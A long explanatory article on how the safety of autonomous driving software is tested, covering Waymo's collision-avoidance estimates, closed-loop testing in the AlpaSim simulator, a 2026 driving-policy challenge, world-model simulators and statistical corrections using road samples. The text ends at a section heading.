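The software plausibly reacted at least a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person would have. The size of the benefit is much less certain because it depends on the response time Waymo assigned to the human, which depends on when the child counts as a surprise in the model. A child running at 3 metres per second covers only 75 centimetres in a quarter of a second. Measuring the response time from when the child's head appeared between the cars, rather than from when the child stepped into the lane, could change the result by several miles per hour.

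The approach speed matters at least as much. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues for comparing the software with a careful and competent human driver, who would adjust to the visible risks before any child appeared. In his view, a child stepping out between vehicles is an ordinary event outside a school at drop-off time, and NIEON does not account for any caution that was due beforehand.

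A slower approach could have prevented the collision. Waymo's car had more than 3 metres left when it began to brake. At 15 mph, with the same reaction time and rate of braking, it would have needed only 2.8 metres and stopped before reaching the child. If the simulated human took one second to react, a person with that reaction time who approached at 14 mph would also have stopped just short. These estimates assume that the child appeared when the car was at the same distance and did not run further into its path. On those assumptions, driving 3 mph slower would have helped the human more than reacting as quickly as the software, because a human who reacted that quickly at the original speed would still have hit the child at 6 mph.

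In Waymo's defence, the speed limit at the point of collision was 25 mph, according to the NTSB, so the car was already going 8 mph below it. A zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet earlier. But the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned a corner, so it may have been driving slowly because of the children or may have been picking up speed. The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish which. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that NHTSA's investigation covers this question, examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they obey speed limits.

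Scanlon and colleagues had already said in the 2022 study that NIEON evaluates only the response to a conflict, and they suggested building a second model for the caution that comes before the conflict. Koopman's criticism therefore applies less to the research than to Waymo's public use of the result.

All of these comparisons come from the company whose product they assess. Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) pointed out that the Chandler study was not independent. Waymo took some precautions, such as hiring an outside firm for the reconstructions and publishing its methods in detail, but nobody else can rerun the tests without its software and simulator. The Santa Monica estimate would be much easier to check, because an outside expert would need only the video, a record of the car's speed and the response time that Waymo assumed for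 the human.

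## Driving through reconstructed scenes in the AlpaSim simulator

NVIDIA released the AlpaSim simulator openly in October 2025, so anyone can run it, unlike Waymo's crash tests, which only Waymo can rerun. AlpaSim takes a recorded drive, rebuilds the street in 3D and lets a driving policy drive through it. It renders new camera images from wherever the ego vehicle goes, because an end-to-end model needs them to drive.

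### From a recording to a drivable scene

AlpaSim's neural reconstructions use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small, semi-transparent ellipsoids. Researchers call these ellipsoids Gaussians because their opacity fades from the centre outwards along a bell curve. Each has a position, size, rotation, opacity and colour. To draw an image, the software projects the ellipsoids onto the camera's view as soft-edged spots and blends them where they overlap.

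To fit the cloud to a log, the software renders the cloud from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image and adjusts the ellipsoids slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the cloud looks like the real street from the recorded positions, and usually from nearby ones too. Vehicles and pedestrians have their own ellipsoids, which move over time, and the sky is a separate backdrop. NVIDIA's standard software, NuRec, takes about 75 minutes per scene.

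The test then runs in a loop. The simulator renders camera images from the ego vehicle's current position, and the policy turns them into a plan, typically a series of points for the next few seconds. A controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan. A vehicle model calculates where those commands take the car, and the simulator renders new images from there. In the AlpaSim challenge, the loop runs ten times a second.

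The vehicle model can be very simple. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro NCAP*, used one that treats the car as a bicycle, with position (x, y), heading θ, speed v, steering angle δ, acceleration a and distance L between the axles:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = (v tan δ)/L,  dv/dt = a

According to the third equation, a car with axles 2.8 metres apart, travelling at 30 km/h with its wheels two degrees from straight ahead, will turn by about three degrees in half a second. The model leaves out friction, suspension and control delays, so it is of little use for predicting emergency manoeuvres on a wet road.

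### Scoring a plan without driving it

Running this loop takes a lot of computing, so researchers would prefer to judge a policy from its plans alone. The measure that takes the least computing is the plan's average distance from the human's recorded path. As described earlier, it can give a harmless drop in speed an error of 18.75 metres and a swerve off the road an error of only 0.90 metres, because errors along the road keep growing, while a small sideways error is enough to take the car out of its lane. A car doing 70 km/h instead of 100 falls another 8.3 metres behind the recording every second, which averages 18.75 metres over a four-second plan at half-second intervals.

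NAVSIM instead simulates four seconds of driving along the plan, and its original score has roughly this form:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort)

Because the first two terms multiply the rest, leaving the road reduces the score to zero. KE:SAI applied a simplified version of the score to the same two plans, giving the slower car 0.70 and the swerving car 0.

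NAVSIM's second version also tests recovery. Before the evaluation, it renders extra views from positions, headings and speeds that differ from the recording. The score gives more weight to the views closest to where the policy's first plan would have led. But these views all lie near the human driver's path, and the policy never sees an image that resulted from its own driving.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 ordinary turns at junctions from AlpaSim and two similar simulators, HUGSIM and Odyssey. On NAVSIM, four leading models planned between 86% and 95% of turns correctly under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same models completed between 9% and 68% of the collected turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. When they failed, the cars mostly left the road, hit something beside it, stalled or missed the turn, and other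 traffic was seldom the cause.

The recorded human drives passed all the turns in AlpaSim but only 88% in HUGSIM and 89% in Odyssey. The human drivers presumably did not leave the road or hit anything, so some of the models' recorded failures in those two simulators probably come from errors in the maps or the scoring. These errors are far too few to explain the models' results.

### How small errors grow

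The standard explanation is compounding error, the tendency of imitation-trained policies to make further mistakes once a first one has taken them somewhere unfamiliar.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose that a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the human driver also reached. A drive has T steps, and each step spent driving badly costs 1. If the policy recovers from each mistake immediately, the expected cost of the drive is about εT. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step t spoils all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

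ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. A 20-second drive with ten plans a second has 200 steps. If ε is one in a thousand, a policy that always recovers will spend 0.2 steps driving badly on average, and one that never recovers may spend 20. An open-loop test measures only ε, so it would give both policies the same score.

Real policies fall between these extremes. Gao, Gao and colleagues measured how often the challenge organisers' baseline model planned a path that strayed more than a metre sideways from the human's inside a junction. This happened in 2–3% of frames when the model planned from the human's recorded positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. On straight roads, most models steered back after drifting, and four of those tested passed about 90% of the straight stretches in Odyssey.

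The researchers also rotated the car by four degrees at the entrance to junctions where a model normally completed the turn. For each of three models, rotating the car to one side caused it to fail between a fifth and a third of these turns, while rotating it to the other side did no harm. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. The researchers then corrected the plans in 71 failed turns for the error in the car's heading, typically by less than two degrees. The car completed 36 of these turns after the correction, but only three when the plans were rotated by the same amount in random directions. This is good evidence that small, uncorrected heading errors cause many of the failures, although about half the failed turns must have had some other cause as well.

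### Bad images, bad plans or bad steering

A policy may drive badly in a simulator only because the rendered images differ from real ones. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested this in 2024 with UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners that were then among the best in open-loop tests. Rendering made little difference to UniAD, whose average error over a three-second plan was 1.16 metres on real images and 1.24 metres on rendered ones.

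They then built closed-loop tests modelled on those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They removed the moving traffic from 14 recordings and placed one vehicle on a collision course, about four seconds from impact. The vehicle was standing in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. Plans taken directly from the networks led to a collision in 89% of runs for UniAD and 93% for VAD.

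The networks had usually detected the other vehicle. When Ljungbergh and colleagues replaced the planning with a simple rule that braked if either network detected an object less than two seconds ahead, the car hit the stationary vehicle in under 10% of runs. Without that rule, UniAD hit it in 88% of runs and VAD in 96%. UniAD normally includes a step that adjusts its plan to avoid detected objects, which lowered its overall collision rate to 69%. The training recordings contained no imminent collisions, so the planners would probably have done badly here even without earlier mistakes of their own, and the results therefore do not isolate compounding error.

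Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, separated the two effects on ordinary drives. They gave three planners real and reconstructed images from the same recorded positions and found very similar errors. When UniAD drove by itself, its errors became much larger, especially towards the end of each plan. Lin and colleagues concluded that the rendering was a minor cause. This conclusion is sound for positions on the recorded path, where the reconstruction fits best, but the comparison did not test images from several metres away.

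They also trained an add-on for the planners using simulated drives that deviated from the recordings. In scenes not used in training, UniAD's average route completion rose from 39% to 94%. This would be expected if unfamiliar positions were the main problem, but the training drives and the test both came from HUGSIM, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that simulator.

Some failures originate in the shape of the plan. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, studied planners including generative ones, which gradually turn random noise into a path. In plans from one of these, VaVAM, 44% of the points required acceleration, jerk or turning beyond set limits. VaVAM's plans were also closer to the human's path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in drives it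 completed (2.0 metres).

Zhang and colleagues added a step that keeps the end of each plan and smooths the points before it. This changed VaVAM's average distance from the human's path by three centimetres, but raised its score on one set of HUGSIM scenes from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. UniAD's score rose by 9.5 points even though its plans moved three centimetres further from the human's path.

In AlpaSim, the smoothing raised VaVAM's score from 11.0 to 24.5. Replacing the simulator's default controller, without smoothing, raised it to 32.8. The network stayed the same, so a closed-loop score measures the policy and its controller together. A developer who tests with a controller other than the car's may learn little about how the car will drive.

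### The 2026 challenge

NVIDIA, KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong organised a public competition in AlpaSim to compare policies under the same conditions. Teams submitted their software, and the organisers ran it on thousands of private scenes. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), one track used scenes from nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America, and the other used nuPlan, an older dataset. Policies had to fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a plan every tenth of a second. Each team could make only three official submissions a month, which limited how far it could tune its policy to the private scenes.

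A drive scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres or more sideways from the route. Otherwise, its score is

min(p/0.8, 1)

where p is the car's progress as a fraction of the human's. A policy can therefore cover a fifth less distance than the human without penalty, while one that covers 60% scores 0.75.

The leaderboard combines these scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the policies and the difficulty of the scenes together. A simple average would depend on how many easy scenes the organisers included. In the simplest version of the method, a policy with ability a succeeds in a scene of difficulty d with probability 1/(1 + exp(d − a)). Success in a scene where most policies fail then indicates high ability. The result is a ranking of policies that cannot be converted into a crash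 rate.

The scoring needed several fixes. In an early version, it recorded violations in some scenes even when the car followed the human driver's recorded path. On October 22, nine days before the deadline for the nine-country track, the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed cars for leaving the route, and rescored all entries. Competitors could see what had changed because the simulator and its list of known problems were public, which is rarely possible with a company's internal tests.

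Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, describe the policy that ranked third on the private leaderboard. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can follow a lane and the car ahead but cannot turn at intersections. They did not change the part that processes images, and they trained only 5% of the weights, first on recorded human driving and then in AlpaSim.

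The AlpaSim training addresses compounding error by having the policy drive through the training scenes and make its own mistakes. A separate program with access to a map and the human's route calculates a path back from the positions the policy reached, and the policy learns to produce that path. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed the general method, called DAgger, in 2011. On the team's own test of 433 scenes, openpilot originally scored 0.377. Training on recorded driving raised this to 0.766, and training in the simulator raised it to 0.907. Turns improved most, but the number of at-fault collisions with something ahead stayed at about 15 because the training never taught the policy to slow down.

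On the same exam, the order of the policies bears little relation to their order on NAVSIM:

| Policy | Trained in AlpaSim | NAVSIM (of 100) | AlpaSim exam (of 1) | HUGSIM (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | No | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
| WA-JEPA | No | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | No | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| Organisers' baseline | Yes | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | Yes | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |

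Part of the difference in AlpaSim comes from familiarity with the simulator. *LaWanle* found the same pattern in turns, where models completed an average of 64% in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the other two. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 completed 66% in AlpaSim and 28% in Odyssey. A policy can evidently learn the peculiarities of one simulator, so a good score in a second simulator is more useful than a slightly better score in the first.

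The 0.907 also needs some caution. None of the 433 exam scenes was used for training, but Gao, Liu and colleagues report that they chose the training recipe, the driving rules and the submitted version by their results on this exam. A team that tries many variants and keeps the best will tend to keep some that were merely lucky on those scenes. The private leaderboard is a fairer test, and third place there shows that the policy is good, but its rating of 2,497 is on a different scale, so it can't be used to work out how much of the 0.907 would hold up on new scenes. In HUGSIM, which the team did not use for training or selection, Lao Siji's lead over the organisers' baseline shrinks from 0.133 to 0.003.

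Most of Lao Siji's lead in AlpaSim comes from a hand-written rule. The rule limits the car's speed using an estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead, which Lao Siji inherits from openpilot. Without this limit, at-fault front collisions rise from 15 to 76. When the network's plans go directly to the simulator's controller, Lao Siji scores 0.785, which is statistically indistinguishable from the baseline's 0.774. This hardly matters to a buyer of the complete system, but the headline score overstates how well the network itself drives.

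### Traffic that repeats the recording

The nine-country track uses log replay, so other road users do not react to the ego vehicle. If the human driver waited at a stop line for a van to pass, a policy that sets off two seconds earlier will meet the van in the middle of the junction, and the van will not brake. This seems to happen often. Gao, Liu and colleagues could compare the timing in 35 of Lao Siji's at-fault front collisions, and in 31 of them the policy was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. Log replay can't show which of these would have been real crashes and which the other driver would have avoided by slowing down.

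A policy that stops correctly but pulls away later than the human did may also be hit by the recorded car behind. Gao, Liu and colleagues tried making their policy stop exactly where the human had, and for as long, but found no measurable benefit. As with Waymo's collision avoidance tests, judging rear-end crashes fairly requires the drivers behind to react as real ones do.

The score also ignores traffic lights. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AXE*, an entry from the Korean university KAIST, that their planner can drive through a red light because its training labels do not include the state of the lights. The planner chooses among 8,192 possible paths based on predicted collisions, road boundaries, progress and similarity to human driving. They then refined it in AlpaSim with a reward that penalises collisions, leaving the road and straying more than a metre from the route.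 This is sensible preparation for the challenge, but a car that ignores red lights could still score well despite being unfit for the road.

### Images away from the recorded route

The reconstruction has less recorded data to draw on as the ego vehicle moves further from the recorded path. Ljungbergh and colleagues saw visible errors after large deviations and when other vehicles came very close, which is when accurate images matter most for testing a policy. Their renderer also could not handle rain or the changing shape of a walking person, so they left pedestrians out of the tests. Lin and colleagues discarded simulated training drives that strayed too far from the recording.

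The challenge's four-metre limit keeps the car roughly where the images are reliable, but it also rules out some good driving. A policy that crossed two lanes to avoid a collision would score zero, as would one that took a different but equally safe route. Even within the limit, the comparisons with real images used the recorded positions, where real images exist, so they do not measure how much rendering errors change a policy's behaviour three metres from the recorded path.

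Reconstruction is also slow. At 75 minutes per scene, a million recordings would take one machine more than 140 years. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) replaces the fitting process with a network trained on about 40,000 recordings to predict the ellipsoids directly. It takes about 1.5 seconds per scene, so a million would take 17 days. The images are somewhat less accurate, and because the network describes each moving ellipsoid's path with only three points, it can't reproduce the quick movements of a pedestrian's limbs.

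To find out whether the loss of quality matters, NVIDIA ran five policies through 140 scenes, six times each, with both kinds of reconstruction. It ranked the policies by their collisions and departures from the road, and the order was the same for both kinds. Two random orderings of five policies would agree once in 120 times, so this is unlikely to be luck.

The test is fairly easy, though, if the policies differ widely in quality. Developers more often need to compare two versions of the same policy, where the difference may be small. With 840 drives per policy and a failure rate of 10%, chance makes the measured rate uncertain by about two percentage points either way, and probably by more, since the six runs of each scene are similar. Both sets of drives also used the same simulator and policies, and differed only in the reconstruction. The agreement shows that the fast method can replace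 the slow one for ranking policies like these, but an error shared by both reconstructions could give the same ranking in each, and that ranking might not match how the policies perform on real roads.

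## Testing in scenes generated by world models

A world model generates sensor data instead of reconstructing it from a recording, so it can show places and events that no car has recorded. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive 3D environments. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded suburban street. Developers and researchers disagree about whether a car's behaviour in such scenes is evidence of how safely it drives.

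### How a world model continues a scene

Waymo's announcement does not describe how the model works. NVIDIA has openly released a comparable model, OmniDreams, and its technical report, *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), explains in detail how that model works.

OmniDreams starts from one camera image, a text description of the weather and lighting, and a simple drawing of the scene from the camera's viewpoint, with lines for the lanes and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians. From these it generates a short block of video. The policy plans a path from the video, the AlpaSim simulator moves the car along that path, and the drawing changes to match the car's new position. OmniDreams then generates the next block, xₜ, as a random sample from

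p(xₜ | recent blocks, cₜ)

where cₜ is the text and the updated drawing, through which the car's actions affect the images. NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries, starting from its general video model, Cosmos.

Each block builds on generated video, so errors accumulate much as they do in a driving policy. NVIDIA trains the model on its own output to counter this, which is also similar to the remedy for driving policies. Quality still falls over time. The Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much a set of videos differs statistically from real ones, rises from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a run to 268.4 between seconds 15 and 20. The model also directly uses only the first image and about the last second of video, so a shop front that a truck hides for several seconds may look different when it reappears.

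The four-camera version generates video in blocks of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and the car has to follow its latest plan until each block ends. At 30 km/h it travels 4.4 metres in that time. A quarter of a second had a large effect on the estimated impact speed in the Santa Monica collision, so a delay of up to half a second could determine the result of an emergency braking test.

### What Waymo showed

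Waymo's cars also use lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, so a simulator that produces only camera images is not enough to test them. Genie 3 learned from ordinary two-dimensional video, and Waymo trained it further to produce the three-dimensional lidar data that its own sensors would register. To simulate an elephant, the model presumably combines the shape it learned from video with the way lidar registers other large objects. This may work well for solid objects, but floods are harder to simulate because still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor and leave gaps in the data where the road should be. If the generated water reflects the pulses as asphalt does, the driving software will receive different data from what it would in a real flood.

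Engineers can control the scene in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, for example to find out whether a car that gave way could safely have kept going. They can edit the scene's layout, including the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use written instructions to change the weather or time of day, or to create an entire scene.

When engineers make the car drive on instead of giving way, either the world model or the engineer who edits the layout determines how the other driver responds, and the test result depends on that response.

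Waymo can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what all of its own cameras and lidar would record. The company says this gives the highest realism because the scene comes from actual footage. However, a forward-facing camera doesn't record the view behind the car or exact distances, so the model has to generate both.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Waymo gave no measure of how closely its software's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on real drives. For ordinary traffic, it could measure this by generating versions of drives already recorded during its nearly 200 million driverless miles. For rare events, such as meeting an elephant, it may have no recording to compare against.

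### OmniDreams against a reconstruction

NVIDIA made a comparison of this kind in June 2026, but it compared OmniDreams with another simulator rather than with real-world driving. It ran the same policies in AlpaSim with camera images from either OmniDreams or the usual NuRec reconstructions. The traffic, physics and starting conditions stayed the same, so any difference in the driving had to come from the images or from chance.

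Four policies each drove through 501 scenes, for 20 seconds per scene. Three were versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, using four cameras, two cameras and one camera. The fourth was a smaller policy that NVIDIA made by retraining OmniDreams itself to drive. The main measure combined collisions and departures from the road, and NVIDIA also counted front, side and rear collisions separately. An incident counted only if the car was within four metres of the recorded path.

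On the main measure, the policies ranked in the same order in both simulators. The retrained OmniDreams had the fewest incidents, followed by Alpamayo with four, two and one cameras. NVIDIA concludes from this order that OmniDreams is a "faithful proxy" for evaluating policies. NVIDIA also charts the incident rates, but does not base its conclusion on how close they were in the two simulators.

This is a fairly weak test. Three of the four policies are Alpamayo with different numbers of cameras, and almost any working simulator should rank it higher when it has more cameras. That leaves only the fourth policy's place, which a random guess would get right one time in four, compared with one in 24 for guessing the whole ranking. The fourth policy is also derived from the simulator, which could give it an advantage on OmniDreams's images. It came first with NuRec too, so this cannot be the whole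 reason for its lead.

The size of the gap between policies also matters. In a separate AlpaSim test on 574 scenes, the retrained OmniDreams had a collision rate of 4.2% and Alpamayo 1.5 had 6.9%. As in NVIDIA's test of its fast reconstruction method, matching rankings of policies this different do not show that the simulator can distinguish two similar versions of one policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, adds that agreement on rankings depends on the policies tested. A simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated images.

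The experiment also stayed close to the recorded path, where reconstruction works best and a generator is least needed. The four-metre limit comes from NVIDIA's test protocol for Alpamayo 1.5, and NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a good substitute for the real recording this close to the path. Further away, NVIDIA measured only how realistic the videos looked, and OmniDreams kept its quality while NuRec's fell quickly. However, if the car turns into a side road that nobody filmed, OmniDreams can generate plausible buildings and parked cars that differ from the real ones. This may not matter for a general test of turning, but it does if the developer wants to know whether the car can handle that particular junction.

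Because the traffic was the same in both simulators, the comparison could not test whether generated road users behave realistically. OmniDreams also needs far more computing power than reconstruction does. The four-camera version produces 12 frames a second on one NVIDIA GB300 processor and needs several to run in real time.

### Reproducing a known failure

*X-World 1.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese carmaker XPeng uses a world model for a narrower purpose, to recreate a mistake its driving policy has already made and check whether an update fixes it. The simulation begins with a real recording from shortly before the mistake, to give the policy time to take in the situation. The policy then drives while the model generates the views from seven cameras. Engineers can change the traffic or the lights while using a reconstruction or photographs of the location to keep the buildings and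 road layout close to the original.

XPeng's reviewers compared X-World 1.6 with version 1.0 using the same recorded failures and driving policy. The new version reproduced the failure more faithfully in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and less faithfully in 3.6%. These figures show progress, but XPeng does not report how often either version reproduces the failure at all. A case counts as about equal if both versions reproduce the failure, and presumably also if neither does.

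XPeng also compared the paths the policy planned from generated video with those it planned from the corresponding real video. The average distance between their endpoints was 20.9% smaller than with version 1.0. The share of cases that differed by less than five metres rose by 10.6 percentage points, so at least a tenth of the cases differed by five metres or more in version 1.0.

The missing reproduction rate matters because a repair can only be tested in a scene where the old policy still fails. Suppose a policy once ran a red light, but in the generated scene the light is easier to see and the old policy stops. The updated policy will probably stop too, even if the update fixed nothing. Developers therefore need to run the old policy first. They also need several runs, because the generated video varies randomly. If the old policy fails in half of its runs, an update that changed nothing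 would still pass a single run half the time, but it would pass all of five independent runs only about 3% of the time.

A fix that looks convincing in X-World would still need road testing. XPeng says its road testers noticed improvements in policies trained with the model, but it gives no road-test figures. The company also acknowledges that when something blocks the view for a long time, the model may not accurately reproduce what was behind it.

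### Skipping the images

Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, avoid generating images altogether. The first part of an end-to-end model, called the encoder, turns camera images into a large set of numbers that describe the surroundings, and the later parts plan from these numbers. FlowSim predicts the numbers directly:

Ẑₜ = f(Zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, Mₜ, eₜ)

Here Z is the encoder's output, A describes the other road users, M is the map and e is the ego vehicle's movement. Training adjusts f so that its prediction Ẑₜ is as close as possible to the Zₜ that the encoder produced from real images. The policy's weights do not change.

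The researchers, at BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, then measured how far the policy's planned path moved when simulated input replaced real images. For the end-to-end planner UniAD, they compared FlowSim with DreamForge, a world model that generates images, and SplatAD, a neural reconstruction. The table gives the average distance between the two paths, by how far ahead the simulator had to predict.

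| Simulator | 0.5 seconds ahead | 1.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4 seconds | Computing time at 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowSim | 0.53 m | 0.61 m | 0.60 m | 0.66 m | 0.04 s |
| DreamForge | 0.30 m | 0.99 m | 0.97 m | 0.99 m | 726 s |
| SplatAD | 0.31 m | 0.61 m | 0.61 m | 0.61 m | 0.13 s |

SplatAD does not predict the future, so its last three results are the same measurement. Its first result is better because UniAD also received real images from the preceding moments.

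FlowSim is much faster than DreamForge and more accurate beyond half a second, though no more accurate than the reconstruction at four seconds. Its results in the table depend on starting each prediction from real camera data. When it started from its own earlier predictions, the difference at four seconds rose to 0.77 metres, still smaller than DreamForge's.

Most of these tests used the recorded positions of the car and other road users, because otherwise there would be no real images to compare with. Wu and colleagues give one closed-loop example, in which they made a vehicle that had stopped at a red light keep driving instead. The simulation remained coherent for 5.5 seconds, but no real drive exists to check it against.

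FlowSim skips the images, so it also skips the encoder, the part of the policy that recognises what is in them. It can reproduce an encoder's mistake, such as taking an elephant for a bridge, only if it has learned that mistake from similar real images. FlowSim is therefore better suited to testing how a policy plans around familiar objects than whether it recognises unfamiliar ones. Each encoder also needs its own FlowSim, so if an update changes the encoder, differences between the old and new policies' results may come partly from the change of simulator.

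### Whether a generated elephant is evidence

Supporters of generated tests argue that there is often no alternative. In *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, James (2025) argues for the driving company's model on the grounds that real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce, and that test tracks cannot capture everything that happens on the road. No fleet is likely to record enough tornadoes to test each new version of its software, so a developer who refuses to use generated ones may have to release the software without testing it in tornadoes.

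*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) replies that a world model is itself an unverified product of training. Engineers can check the physical equations in a conventional simulator and compare a reconstruction with its recording, but a generated event may allow neither check. A test with a generated elephant then shows how the policy responds to the model's version of an elephant, which may be easier or harder to deal with than a real one.

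Unusual actions by the car cause a similar problem. A world model learns what tends to follow a car's actions from recordings of normal human driving. These recordings contain few examples of things that humans rarely do but a tested policy might, such as continuing towards a pedestrian without braking. They also show many pedestrians who got out of the way in time and very few who were hit, so a generated pedestrian may avoid the car more often than a real one would.

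A world model that generates more realistic images doesn't necessarily follow the car's actions more accurately. When Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving world models, Vista and Epona, the one with better visual quality was worse at following the car's actions. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result shows that developers can't choose a simulator by visual quality alone.

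Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence. At the first, the scenes only look plausible. At the second, they also respond to the car's actions. The third requires developers to state the conditions and length of run for which the model is valid, and to make it reject anything else. The fourth requires a way to tell the simulator's errors from the policy's. The fifth requires showing that simulated results match real ones within the stated conditions, and only then would a test count as evidence of safety. OmniDreams's comparison with NuRec falls short of the fifth level because it does not compare simulated results with real driving. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that their levels are sufficient or in the right order.

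Taken strictly, this standard would permanently exclude generated tornadoes, since nobody could collect enough recordings of real ones to compare. Developers could make the comparison for less exotic events, such as wrong-way driving, which is rare but has been recorded. They could follow *WorldLens* (2025), a set of tests for driving world models that includes a comparison of the paths a planner chooses on generated and real video.

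A failure in a generated scene is useful even if the world model is imperfect, because engineers can examine it. If the car drives into an elephant standing in plain view, the policy probably has a defect, even if the elephant's details are inaccurate. If the elephant appeared from nowhere, the generator is at fault. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for selecting tests from generated driving scenes, tries to reject such misleading cases automatically. It was mainly tested on artificial errors, so it is uncertain how well it rejects errors made by an actual world model.

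An animal's movement is harder to judge. OmniDreams normally takes the position of every moving object from the boxes in its drawing. If an engineer adds an elephant to the first image without adding a box to the drawing, the two conflict. NVIDIA therefore trained a variant that infers the object's movement from the preceding video, but this movement is plausible at best. AlpaSim would presumably not register a collision with an object that has no box, so someone would have to watch the video to spot one.

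A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a policy has a particular defect, and a generated test reveals the defect 60% of the time if it exists but produces a false failure 20% of the time if it does not. After a failure, the probability of a defect rises to 25%, and the engineers can investigate. After a pass, it falls only to about 5%. The strength of both results depends on how often the test misses real defects and how often it produces false failures. Waymo, NVIDIA and XPeng do not give these rates for their models.

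Running more tests does not solve this problem. If a policy handles 300 independently generated animal encounters without a failure, its failure rate in such encounters is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for crash-free miles. But that limit applies only to animals the world model generates. If those are slower or easier to see than real ones, the policy could fail in 10% of real encounters, and another 300,000 generated encounters might not reveal it.

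## Measuring whether simulation predicts the road

To find out whether a simulator makes driving easier than it really is, a developer has to compare its results with results from the road. Engineers call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that this gap can mislead testers in either direction. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, while a harder one produces false alarms that lead engineers to look for faults the car does not have.

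Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. About three-quarters tried to narrow it, for example with more realistic images or traffic. Only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as checking both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. More realistic images alone do not show that a policy will get the same result in simulated and real tests.

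### Correcting a small road sample

Road tests cost more than simulations, but simulations may be wrong. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by NVIDIA, combines the two using control variates, a standard statistical technique that uses a less expensive measurement to reduce the random error in a more expensive one.

Suppose a developer wants to know how far its car stays from other vehicles at intersections. The car drives through 138 intersections, and the developer averages the distance to the nearest vehicle. Those intersections may have been unusually quiet by chance, which would raise the average. To check, the developer runs the same 138 situations in a simulator, along with 781 others. If the simulated distances are larger in the 138 than in the 781, the road sample was probably quieter than usual, and the developer lowers the road average to compensate.

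Let F be a result on the road, G the simulated result in the same situation, and G′ the result of an extra simulation with no road counterpart. With n pairs and k extra simulations, the estimate of the true road average is

μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) · Σ βG′ⱼ

This equals the road average plus a correction, which is β times the difference between the two simulated averages. The best value of β is

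β = k/(k + n) × Cov(G, F)/Var(G)

The first factor shrinks the correction slightly because the extra simulations are also a limited sample. The second is the slope of the line that best predicts the road result from the simulated one.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ, which measures how closely the road and simulated results rise and fall together. It is 1 if all the pairs lie on one rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. With the best β, the variance of the estimate, a measure of its uncertainty, is

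Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²) × Var(F)

Without any simulation it would be Var(F)/n, so the expression in brackets is the share of the variance that remains.

### How 138 drives gave the precision of 807

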